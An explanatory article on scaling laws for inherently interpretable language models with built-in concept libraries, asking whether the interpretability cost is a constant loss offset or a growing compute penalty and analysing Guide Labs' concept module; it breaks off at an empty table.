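# Do language models with built-in concept libraries pay a scaling penalty or a constant offset in loss?

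## What does it mean to build a concept library into a language model?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Even people who can read the billions of numbers inside most language models can't say in ordinary words what most of them stand for. To make a model easier to understand, developers can try building in a concept library, which is a list of topics and traits that a person would recognise, such as "state elections" or "sarcasm". They write the list before training and make it part of the model, so that each prediction passes at least partly through the named concepts. A user can then see which concepts made a word more likely, and can increase or reduce a concept's influence.

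Much of the evidence on how such models behave as they grow comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 33,732 labels and a family of language models trained around it. This constraint may make a model worse at predicting text. Researchers measure prediction error as loss, and they relate loss to training compute.

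### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The most common kind of model takes a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability.

The loss measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, and lower is better. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, measured in nats. If the model gives two true tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, they contribute 0.69 and 3.00 nats, so the average loss is about 1.84 nats. Small differences can matter, because an extra 0.1 nats means that the model typically gives the true token about 10 percent less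 probability.

Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that training takes. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of compute, or of parameters and tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in each of these quantities. Suppose a family of models has a loss of 3.00 nats at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and its loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 0.89, which gives 2.67 nats, and another factor of ten gives 2.38. On logarithmic axes these points lie on a straight line whose slope, −0.05,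 is the loss exponent. A more negative exponent means the loss falls faster as compute grows.

A pure power law would eventually take the loss to zero, which real text does not allow, since even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

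E is the irreducible loss, which they interpret as the entropy of natural text. The second term is the extra loss from having finitely many parameters, and the third is the extra loss from finite training. Both forms remain in use. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), for instance, drops the constant because a pure power law reduces each architecture to two numbers that are easy to compare. But if the true curve has a floor, the slope of the fitted straight line depends on which part of the curve the experiments covered.

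A fixed compute budget can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot of it. A compute-optimal model has the split that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for this split at nine compute budgets. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, adjusting the number of tokens to keep the compute constant. The models trained at one budget form an IsoFLOP slice. Plotted against model size, the losses in a slice form a valley, and the bottom marks the best size. Using more than 400 training runs and three estimation methods, they consistently found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, so a model with four times the compute should have about twice the parameters and train on about twice the tokens. They tested this with Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from the arithmetic above, which outperformed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter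 model trained with the same compute on far fewer tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues had earlier given different advice, that ten times the compute should go towards a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for every run, and they also point out that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Any peculiarities of the small models used to fit a scaling law also affect its predictions for larger ones.

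Developers today often choose to train a smaller model well past the compute-optimal Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the resulting model takes less compute to run. The compute-optimal point is still the natural place to compare two architectures, though, because it gives each one its best size for a given amount of training compute.

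### Predicting the next token or filling in blanks

The models described so far are autoregressive, meaning they produce text from left to right, one token at a time. A masked-diffusion language model instead fills in blanks. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to nearly all, with a mask symbol, and the model has to restore the original tokens from those still visible. To generate text, the model starts from masks and fills them in over several steps, and it can fill in several tokens at each step.

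The losses of autoregressive and diffusion models are hard to compare. An autoregressive model gives the exact probability of a passage as the product of its next-token probabilities. A diffusion model could produce the same passage by uncovering its tokens in a huge number of different orders, and summing over all of them is impractical. Researchers instead estimate an upper bound on the true loss by averaging results over random masking rates. A diffusion model with a reported loss of 3.0 nats may therefore have a lower true loss than an autoregressive model with a loss of 3.0 nats. Researchers can compare two diffusion models if the same team evaluated both with the same estimator, apart from sampling noise.

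*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the IsoFLOP procedure to diffusion models. At a fixed compute budget, loss again falls and then rises as model size grows, but the minimum is at a different size than for autoregressive models. For the compute used to train LLaDA, a published diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, the fitted optimum is 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 80 tokens per parameter.

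Guide Labs works with both autoregressive and diffusion models. It prefers diffusion models because their mask symbol gives them a learned representation of "nothing here". To find out how much a word in the prompt mattered, one can replace it with the mask and see how the output changes. Unlike a standard autoregressive model, a diffusion model is trained throughout on text with such gaps.

### Explaining a model afterwards or designing it to be explained

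Researchers usually train the strongest model they can and look for explanations later, an approach called post-hoc interpretability. One of its tools is the probe, a small classifier that tries to predict from the model's hidden state (the list of numbers the model computes at each token) whether, say, the text is about sport. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains this information, but not that the model uses it. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features have clear meanings, but as Madsen and colleagues note, autoencoders that start from different random seeds produce different sets of features.

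In a cruder test, described in *Interpretable Intelligence*, Guide Labs' chief executive, Adebayo (2024), randomised the last layer of an image classifier and applied fifteen methods that highlight the parts of a picture on which the model supposedly relied. The highlights still looked plausible. Guide Labs has an obvious interest in this argument against post-hoc methods, since it sells the alternative. Its technical report makes the more careful claim that each post-hoc method can succeed in a given case, but nothing in ordinary training guarantees that it will.

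The alternative is to change the training so that the explanation is part of the calculation. Madsen and colleagues call such a model inherently interpretable, but only with respect to particular questions, such as how much a named concept contributed to a given token. The rest of the network remains as hard to understand as before. A concept variable can also carry information that its label doesn't describe, which is called concept leakage. In their example, a variable labeled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The label would then mislead even though the variable's contribution was calculated exactly.

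Post-hoc analysis doesn't change the model, so it doesn't affect the loss. Designing a model for interpretability can raise its loss, because the added parts use compute and the added objectives compete with text prediction.

### From a bottleneck to a library

The idea of routing predictions through concepts is older than large language models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived it for modern neural networks. Its example is a radiologist grading knee arthritis from x-rays. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from the x-ray. A concept bottleneck model first predicts ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then predicts the grade from those findings alone. In symbols, the model computes concepts c = g(x) from the input x, then the output y = f(c).

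Training uses two losses. The concept loss penalises the model when its findings differ from those that human readers recorded, and the task loss penalises a wrong grade. When the two halves train together, a weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network. This design lets people intervene. If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she corrects that value and the grade changes accordingly. She could not do this with a network that predicts the findings as a second output alongside the grade, because such a network does not compute the grade from the findings.

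Ten findings go a long way towards determining an arthritis grade, but no list of concepts goes that far towards determining what a model should generate. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a human face, where one can label hair colour, eye colour and skin tone but hardly everything that distinguishes one face from another. The same is true of text. Guide Labs attaches its concept labels to chunks of roughly 150 tokens of web text, so every token in a chunk has the same labels. A label for Mediterranean cuisine makes "olive" more likely somewhere in the chunk, but it doesn't indicate whether the next token is "olive", "the" or a comma.

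Ismail and colleagues therefore added a second channel of unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. A third loss, the orthogonality loss, pushes the vectors in this channel away from those of the known concepts. Without it, the unknown channel could hold a copy of "hair colour", and editing the labelled version would then change little. Ismail and colleagues tested the design on image generators. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applies the same three losses to a masked language model for protein sequences.

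The extra channel makes the model less interpretable. Koh and colleagues had observed that when information can reach the output by a side route, one can no longer intervene on a single concept in isolation. The more freely a model can use unlabelled channels, the less reason we have to expect a loss of performance, but the less the labelled concepts necessarily explain. Anyone who claims that interpretability reduces performance only slightly therefore has to report how much of the prediction went through the labelled concepts.

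Language also needs a far longer list than ten findings. To build its library, Atlas, Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks. A language model described each chunk with short tags, producing about 500 million in total, of which 14 million were distinct. The team grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. The team wrote separate lists for tone and a few other categories, which brought the library to 33,732 labels. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus of about 1.5 trillion tokens.

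A language model wrote the Atlas names, so they may not be meaningful to people. In a blind comparison, human raters scored how well each name fitted the words most typical of its concept. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This is encouraging, but eight raters and 34 concepts are far too few to judge the library as a whole.

Guide Labs builds the library into a concept module, a layer between the ordinary transformer (the backbone) and the output. The module splits the hidden state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual.

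### The interpretability tax

The interpretability tax is the performance a developer gives up, at equal compute, to make a model interpretable. According to Koh and colleagues, early concept bottlenecks were less accurate than ordinary neural networks, which created the impression of a general trade-off. Most tests of this trade-off compare an interpretable model with an opaque one at a single size, so they don't show whether the gap would be the same or very different at a thousand times the compute.

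Guide Labs asked whether the penalty for building in interpretability is a fixed offset or grows with training compute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's announcement of the technical report, explains that a growing penalty would make interpretability impractical for the largest and most capable models, which are also the ones people most want to be able to inspect. With a fixed offset, a hospital or a regulator might well accept a slightly weaker model whose predictions it can trace, since the loss penalty would not increase with every generation.

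The technical report compares matched families of small models, because training every frontier model twice would be too expensive. The families share a backbone and training data, but only one has the concept module. Both are trained at a series of compute budgets to test whether the family with the module keeps the same compute-optimal scaling as the one without it.

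## How does a constant offset in loss differ from a scaling penalty?

For each of the two matched families, take the lowest loss it reaches at each compute budget. A version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that depends on compute alone can describe either family:

L(C) = L_inf + A·C^(−g)

L_inf is the irreducible loss, written E in the earlier formula. The rest, R = A·C^(−g), is the reducible loss, which more compute can still reduce. A sets its size and the exponent g sets how fast it shrinks. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the Chinchilla data in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* and found g of about 0.16, so ten times the compute removes about 31 percent of the reducible loss.

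A concept module could make this curve worse in four ways:

- A constant offset raises L_inf. The interpretable model is worse by the same number of nats at every budget.
- A constant compute factor raises A. The interpretable model always does as well as an ordinary model with, say, half the compute.
- A smaller exponent lowers g, so the interpretable family improves more slowly.
- A fading overhead weighs heavily on small models and hardly at all on large ones, as with a concept library that stays the same size while the model around it grows.

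"Scaling penalty" usually means a smaller exponent. "Offset" is less clear, because Madsen and colleagues use it for a fixed shift in the fitted exponents, which doesn't produce a fixed difference in loss.

### Converting nats into compute

Suppose the module raises the floor by d nats and changes nothing else. An ordinary model with compute C has a loss of L_inf + R. An interpretable model with k times as much compute has a loss of L_inf + d + R·k^(−g). The compute-equivalent penalty is the value of k that makes the two equal:

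L_inf + d + R·k^(−g) = L_inf + R

k^(−g) = 1 − d/R

k = (1 − d/R)^(−1/g)

k depends on d/R, the offset as a share of the loss that compute can still remove. R shrinks as compute grows and d doesn't, so k rises, and it rises steeply because g is small. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) says that halving the reducible loss requires 2^(1/g) times the resource, which for g = 0.15 is about 100 times the compute.

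To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the ordinary family has R = 0.9 nats at 10²⁰ FLOPs and g = 0.15, so that R falls to 0.45 nats at 10²² and 0.23 at 10²⁴. These invented values are close to the published Chinchilla curve. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) invert that curve to C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5, which gives R = 0.91 nats at 10²⁰ FLOPs and g = 0.154.

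The table applies a constant offset and a scaling penalty separately to the invented curve. The gap is the difference in loss at equal compute, and k is the factor by which the interpretable model's compute must increase to close that gap.

| Cost | Gap at 10²⁰ (nats) | Gap at 10²² | Gap at 10²⁴ | k at 10²⁰ | k at 10²² | k at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of 0.1 nats | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 49 |
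| Constant compute factor of 2 | 0.099 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent of 0.14, equal loss at 10²⁰ | 0 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Fading overhead | 0.099 | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.01 |

At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the offset of 0.1 nats is 44 percent of the ordinary model's remaining reducible loss. An interpretable model therefore needs 49 times as much compute to match it (0.56 to the power −6.67). The penalty becomes infinite at about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, where the ordinary model's reducible loss falls to 0.1 nats. Past that point, no interpretable model with this offset can match it with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also note that the compute ratio is undefined if one method plateaus.

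If the interpretable model needs twice as much compute as the baseline to reach the same loss at every scale, the gap in loss is R·(2^g − 1), or about 11 percent of R. This gap, measured in nats, shrinks as R shrinks, even though the compute factor stays at 2.

With the smaller exponent, the compute penalty is k = (C/10²⁰)^(0.15/0.14 − 1), which keeps growing but never becomes infinite. The loss gap peaks at about 0.023 nats near 10²³ FLOPs, then narrows because both families are approaching the same floor. The loss gap can therefore narrow while the compute penalty grows.

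For the fading overhead, the table assumes that an interpretable model with compute C does as well as an ordinary one with compute C / (1 + √(10²⁰/C)). The square root reflects Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that the best model size grows roughly as the square root of compute, so a fixed-size component's share of the model falls at that rate. At 10²⁰ the overhead wastes half the compute, but k is 1.8 rather than 2 because the extra compute goes into a larger model, where the overhead matters less.

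A constant offset may therefore be the worst of the four outcomes. In this example, at 10²⁴ FLOPs, the smaller exponent requires less than 2 times as much compute, while the offset requires 49 times as much. These figures depend on the sizes I chose for the exponent and the offset. An exponent of 0.10 would require 100 times the compute at 10²⁴ FLOPs, and an offset of 0.01 nats only 1.35 times. To judge whether interpretability takes too much compute, we need to know the size of the effect as well as its type.

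Nats are still a useful measure for a hospital that uses one model and has no plans to train a rival, because a constant offset lowers the model's probabilities by the same proportion at every size. A developer competing at the frontier has more reason to measure the offset in compute. On the invented curve, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOPs lowers the ordinary model's loss by 0.11 nats, so an offset of 0.1 nats cancels nearly all the benefit of a hundredfold increase in compute.

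### Two versions of the compute ratio

Compute ratios have also been used to measure improvements other than architectural ones. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses them for enhancements added after training, by looking for smaller enhanced models that beat larger unenhanced ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) explains that a ratio is preferable to a raw difference in loss because the same loss gap corresponds to different compute gaps depending on the dataset and model size.

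The k above is the extra compute the worse model needs, but one can also calculate the ratio in the other direction. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) calculate how little compute the better model would need to match the worse one's loss. They trained models on data in which some documents appeared many times, and fitted a curve with a floor to six runs without the repeats. The worst amounts of repetition raised the loss by only a few percent, but a 344-million-parameter model with the most damaging repetition did no better than a model trained without repetition with 67 percent as much compute.

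If the penalty is a constant compute factor of two, the interpretable model needs twice the compute to match the ordinary model, and the ordinary model needs half the compute to match the interpretable one. With a constant offset in loss, the factors in the two directions differ. At 10²⁴ FLOPs on the invented curve, the interpretable model would need 49 times more compute to catch up, but the ordinary model could match the interpretable one with about 1/11 of the budget. Any reported compute penalty therefore needs to specify the direction of the comparison.

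### What changes of architecture have cost

Gundlach and colleagues looked for these patterns by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, using models of up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, they fitted exponents of 0.093 for the transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times the compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats and 29 times to reach 2.5. This widening gap is a scaling penalty in the usual sense, and a test at 3.4 nats alone would have missed most of it.

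They also undid four later improvements to the transformer, such as its newer activation function and position encoding. The exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089, and they treat the extra compute needed as a constant factor. That seems reasonable over the range they tested, but if the difference of 0.004 were real and persisted, it would multiply that factor by about 1.5 over four orders of magnitude of compute.

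*M3Former* (2026), which introduces a way of mixing information across a transformer's layers, gives an example of an advantage that shrinks with scale. Its models beat ordinary transformers by 0.085 nats at 100 million parameters and by 0.031 nats at 1.4 billion. The drop in nats isn't enough to show that the advantage is shrinking, since a constant compute factor would also produce one. But by a calculation from the paper's fitted curve, the ordinary transformer needs roughly 1.8 times the compute to catch up at the smaller size and 1.4 times at the larger, so the advantage also shrinks when measured in compute.

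Real penalties may not follow any of the four patterns exactly. Training models in the proportions that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, instead of the Chinchilla proportions, wastes compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that it takes 1.75 times as much compute for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times as much for models the size of PaLM. Gundlach and colleagues find that this penalty first shrinks with scale and then grows, which no single change to L_inf, A or g would produce. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work by Tay and colleagues in which the ranking of architectures changed with scale.

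A more basic doubt is whether an architecture can raise L_inf at all. Gundlach and colleagues treat the irreducible loss as a property of the text, the same for every model. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) does the same, and argues that changes to the architecture normally affect the coefficients but not the exponents. On that view, a concept module would most likely multiply the compute needed to reach a given loss by a constant factor. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and the hypothesis can't hold for every design. A strict bottleneck of ten concepts, for instance, must have a higher L_inf. Whether a looser design also raises L_inf depends on how much information can bypass the concepts.

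### Parallel lines on logarithmic axes

Papers on scaling usually plot loss against compute with both axes logarithmic. Equal vertical distances on such a plot represent equal ratios of loss, because log L₁ − log L₂ = log(L₁/L₂). If two models' lines are parallel, one model's loss is therefore the same percentage above the other's at every level of compute.

An ordinary model family might have a loss of 3.00 nats at 10²⁰ FLOPs, no loss floor and a scaling exponent of 0.05. If an interpretable family's loss is always 3 percent higher, the two lines are parallel on a log-log plot, but the gap falls from 0.09 nats at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 0.06 at 10²⁴. The interpretable family always needs 1.03^(1/0.05), or about 1.8, times as much compute to reach the same loss. If the losses follow pure power laws, parallel lines indicate a constant compute factor. A constant offset in nats would make the lines diverge,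 since the same 0.1 nats is a larger share of a smaller loss.

A floor makes the lines bend on logarithmic axes, because the slope of total loss is −g·R/L and R/L falls as compute grows. If the invented curve has a floor of 1.8 nats, its slope is −0.05 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, a third of the true exponent, and only −0.017 at 10²⁴. A straight line through the losses at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ would predict 1.52 nats at 10²⁴, which is below the floor, whereas the curve's actual value there is 2.03 nats.

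Barkeshli and colleagues found the same problem in real data. For six models from the public Pythia family, leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and made the fit's mean squared error almost ten times larger. They conclude that an accurate scaling curve should bend on logarithmic axes.

The effect on comparisons is worse. The next table gives the slope of a straight line through each family's total loss at 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ FLOPs, using the same four cases and the floor of 1.8 nats.

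| Family | True exponent g | Apparent slope |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.15 | −0.0312 |
| Offset of 0.1 nats | 0.15 | −0.0299 |
| Constant compute factor of 2 | 0.15 | −0.0338 |
| Smaller exponent | 0.14 | −0.0300 |
| Fading overhead | 0.15 in the limit | −0.0351 |

The offset and the smaller exponent give almost the same slope, so this kind of fit cannot distinguish them. The constant factor and the fading overhead both make the interpretable family appear to scale better than the ordinary one, even though it is worse at every budget, because a family that starts further behind can have a steeper line. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) analyses a related distortion. Adding a constant to every model's parameter count makes the slope vary with size, so the single fitted exponent is wrong for most of the range.

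Madsen and colleagues obtain their main loss exponents from a pure power law and estimate the floor in a separate fit, so those exponents need to be read with this table in mind. There can be good reasons to leave out the floor. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* omits it so that every loss converts into a finite amount of compute, although where a real floor exists, this hides the cases in which no amount would be enough. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) finds that the form without a floor fits better when compute excludes the embedding parameters (the tables that turn tokens into vectors), while the form with a floor fits better for total compute.

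### Why subtracting the floor is difficult

One remedy is to subtract L_inf and plot only the reducible loss, which should give a straight line with slope −g. This requires estimating the floor, because nobody observes it directly. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates for web text that range from 1.68 to 2.01 nats, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in the floor distorts the exponent.

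An error in the estimated loss floor also distorts the compute penalty, especially for large models, whose losses are close to the floor. On the invented curve, the offset of 0.1 nats corresponds to a 49-fold compute penalty at 10²⁴ FLOPs. With the same observed loss and exponent, the penalty would be 20-fold if the floor were 0.05 nats lower and about 270-fold if it were 0.05 nats higher.

More careful fitting removes only part of the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of scaling experiments and searched for curves that fitted the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure produced. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The curves' predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of that spread came from imperfect optimisation,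 but on synthetic data two fits within 1 percent of the best possible score still differed by a factor of about 75. A fivefold or even 50-fold compute penalty extrapolated from small models could easily be within this uncertainty.

The raw gap between two matched models is much safer to measure, because it requires no fitted curve and the shared part of the floor cancels. As compute grows from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs, an offset of 0.1 nats would leave the gap unchanged, a constant compute factor of 2 would halve it, and the fading overhead would nearly eliminate it. The smaller exponent would widen the gap from zero to 0.02 nats, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide.

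## How does the concept module work, and how tightly does it constrain the model?

We need to follow a hidden state through Guide Labs' concept module to see how much information can bypass the concepts. Madsen and colleagues describe the module step by step.

### From hidden state to output score

The hidden state h has 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter model. At each token, two small networks called heads take h as input. The known head gives each of the 33,732 library concepts an activation between 0 and 1. The unknown head does the same for 101,196 unlabeled concepts, three times as many.

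Each concept also has an embedding, a learned vector as long as h. The module multiplies every known concept's embedding by its activation and adds up the results, which gives the known part, k̂. The unknown part, û, is the same kind of sum over the unknown concepts. Whatever remains of h is the residual:

ε = h − k̂ − û

The module then adds the three parts together and sends the sum, h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, to the output layer.

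The output layer is linear. It has a vector W_y for each token y in the vocabulary, and the dot product of h̄ with W_y is the token's logit, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the logit splits exactly:

logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. To keep the list readable, the finished models use only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each token.

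A full table of unknown embeddings would contain 101,196 × 4,096, or about 414 million, numbers. Guide Labs replaces it with the product of two smaller matrices, 101,196 × 256 and 256 × 4,096, which together contain about 27 million. Every unknown embedding is therefore a weighted sum of the same 256 vectors, so û can vary in only 256 dimensions, while h can vary in 4,096.

### A worked example

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, h = (2.0, 1.0), and the output vector for "olive" is (1.0, 0.5). An ordinary transformer would give "olive" a logit of 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. Now suppose we add a module with one known concept, Mediterranean cuisine, and one unknown concept.

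| Part | Activation × embedding | Vector | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.8 × (1.5, 0.5) | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.4 |
| Unknown | 0.5 × (1.0, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Residual | none | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| Sum | | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.5 |

A user would learn that Mediterranean cuisine contributed 1.4 of the 2.5 points. But if the known head had missed the topic and given it an activation of 0.1, the known contribution would have fallen to 0.175. The residual would have grown to (1.35, 0.75) and contributed 1.725, and the logit would still have been 2.5.

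Editing a concept changes the output only if the residual stays fixed. Setting the known activation to 0 while leaving the residual at (0.3, 0.4) lowers the logit for "olive" to 1.1, which makes it about a quarter as likely as before relative to any token whose logit stays the same. If the module recalculated the residual after the edit, the new residual would restore what the edit removed, and the output would not change.

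### Where the labels come from

The known head learns its concepts from the Atlas labels. About 33,606 of these name subject matter, roughly 80 name a tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 relate to alignment. To label the full corpus of 11 billion chunks, the team trained a classifier on 2.3 million chunks from the tagged sample. A language-model judge rated the classifier's labels 2.94 out of 5 for relevance on held-out chunks, compared with 3.50 for labels derived directly from the tags. A 3 means "moderately present", so many of the labels are only loosely right. A missing label is even less informative, because nobody recorded which concepts a chunk lacked.

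### Four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, each with a weight of 1. One is the ordinary text-prediction loss, calculated from h̄.

The concept loss compares the known activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the module first combines a concept's activations across the chunk into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

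Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three tokens give a probability of 0.93, so one high activation is enough to make the probability high. (In diffusion models, only the masked tokens count.) The loss then penalises the difference between this probability and the label, which is 1 or 0. An activation of 0.01 at each of 150 tokens would give a probability of 0.78, so the head has to keep activations for absent concepts very close to zero. The formula also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, although a missing label doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

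The reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to supply what the labelled concepts leave out. The head's target is h minus the "ground-truth" known part, which is what k̂ would be if the activations matched the labels. In the example, a label for Mediterranean cuisine makes the ground-truth known part (1.5, 0.5) and the target (0.5, 0.5). The unknown head produced (0.5, 0.2), so its squared error is 0.09. Madsen and colleagues write that a perfect unknown head makes the residual zero, but this is true only if the known activations also match the labels.

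The last loss, the independence loss, penalises correlation between k̂ and û across the tokens in a batch, which serves the same purpose as the earlier orthogonality loss. It penalises only linear relationships, which Madsen and colleagues consider sufficient because the output layer is also linear.

According to their account, the reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown head. The concept loss would then be the only added loss that acts on the backbone, although a later passage implies that the independence loss sometimes did too. The concept loss may act only weakly, because it is averaged over all 33,732 concepts. Giving a present concept a probability of 0.5 adds only about 0.00002 nats to a total loss of 2 or 3 nats. An earlier description of the module, in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), sums over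 the concepts instead of averaging, which would make the concept loss 33,732 times larger at the same weight.

### Teacher forcing and dropout

Both heads start untrained, so their early outputs are useless. During training the module therefore sometimes replaces k̂ with the ground-truth known part, a technique called teacher forcing. This also limits concept leakage, since an activation copied from a label can't carry other information. In the scaling experiments, the probability of replacement falls from 1 to 0.5 over the first tenth of the main training phase, stays there for the rest of that phase, and falls to 0 in the final phase, along with the learning rate. The module replaces the unknown part with the reconstruction target on a similar schedule.

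Teacher forcing may have a drawback of its own. The classifier that produced the labels read the whole chunk, including the words the model has to predict, so the labels can reveal information about those words. A model that learns to rely on this information during training won't have it later. Reducing the replacement probability to zero in the final phase gives the model some time to adjust.

The module also applies dropout to the residual, at a rate of 0.3 in the scaling experiments. In its usual form, dropout sets each number to zero with that probability and scales up the rest to compensate. In the example, dropping the first number of the residual would lower the logit from 2.5 to 2.29. With the larger residual, where the known head missed the topic, the logit would fall to 1.31. Larger residuals therefore make predictions noisier during training, and the backbone can reduce this noise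 by producing hidden states that the two heads can reconstruct. The 8-billion-parameter model used a dropout rate of 0.1 for most of its training and 0.3 after that.

### Is it a bottleneck?

Madsen and colleagues call the module a bottleneck and write that it "forces every prediction to pass through an additive concept representation". But substituting the definition of the residual into the sum gives

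h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

When the model runs without dropout, teacher forcing or edits, the output layer receives exactly the hidden state it would have received without the module. This is true no matter how few concepts the module uses or how badly it recognises them. Madsen and colleagues state this identity in an appendix.

The module's implications for the scaling question are an inference from the equations, not a reported result. The module relabels the hidden state without restricting it, so deleting the module from a trained model would leave the predictions unchanged. The logit would still split exactly even if every concept embedding were replaced with a random vector. An exact split therefore isn't evidence that the named concepts matter, which depends on how much of the logit they contribute.

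The module also can't raise the irreducible loss by limiting what the model can express, since any prediction an ordinary transformer can make remains available. If an interpretable model does worse than an ordinary one with the same backbone and training data, the added losses, the dropout or the teacher forcing used in training must be the cause. In a comparison at equal compute, the operations the module uses are a further disadvantage. The penalty may still not fade as models grow. The concept loss, for instance, could keep pulling the backbone away from the best text predictor at every size. But it would do so by changing what the model learns, and more capacity might let the model satisfy both objectives.

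The description of the released code supports this reading, with one ambiguity. The package, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, adds known features, unknown features and "epsilon", and passes the sum to the output layer. But its documentation describes their sum as only approximately equal to the hidden state. If the code calculates epsilon by subtraction, the only discrepancy should be rounding error from 16-bit arithmetic. Users can check this by comparing the original hidden state with the recomposed one, since the package can return both.

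The package contains no training code, so it is also unclear whether the module recalculates the residual during teacher forcing. If it does so after replacing k̂, the sum is still h, and teacher forcing matters only through its interaction with dropout. If it keeps the old residual, the sum changes. In the example, replacing (1.2, 0.4) with (1.5, 0.5) would raise the logit from 2.5 to 2.85. The label's hint would reach the output layer in full only in this second case.

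The technical report also gives conflicting accounts of teacher forcing for the unknown part. In the main text and the settings of the 8-billion-parameter model, the probability of using the reconstruction target falls from 1 to 0.5. In the settings for the scaling experiments, it rises from 0 to 0.5 and is then 1 throughout the final phase. According to another appendix, however, the model relies fully on its own unknown head in that phase, which would require a probability of 0.

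The text accompanying the settings for the scaling experiments defines the listed number as the probability of using the ground truth. The number may instead be the probability of using the model's own output, in which case the accounts would roughly agree. But if the stated definition is correct and the module recalculates the residual, then in the final phase the target would have supplied nearly everything the residual normally holds. Dropout would have acted only on the known head's errors, and the models would have finished training under much less pressure to use their concepts than the main text suggests.

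### What changing the module does

Madsen and colleagues tested several design choices by changing one setting at a time in a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. They trained each version on 30 billion tokens according to the paper's text, or 20 billion according to its list of settings. Their measures included accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, and the concept share, the fraction of the logit's total magnitude that comes from the known and unknown parts. They also measured the name match by having a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well the words a concept promotes fit its name.

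| Comparison | Text prediction and benchmarks | Concept measures |
|---|---|---|
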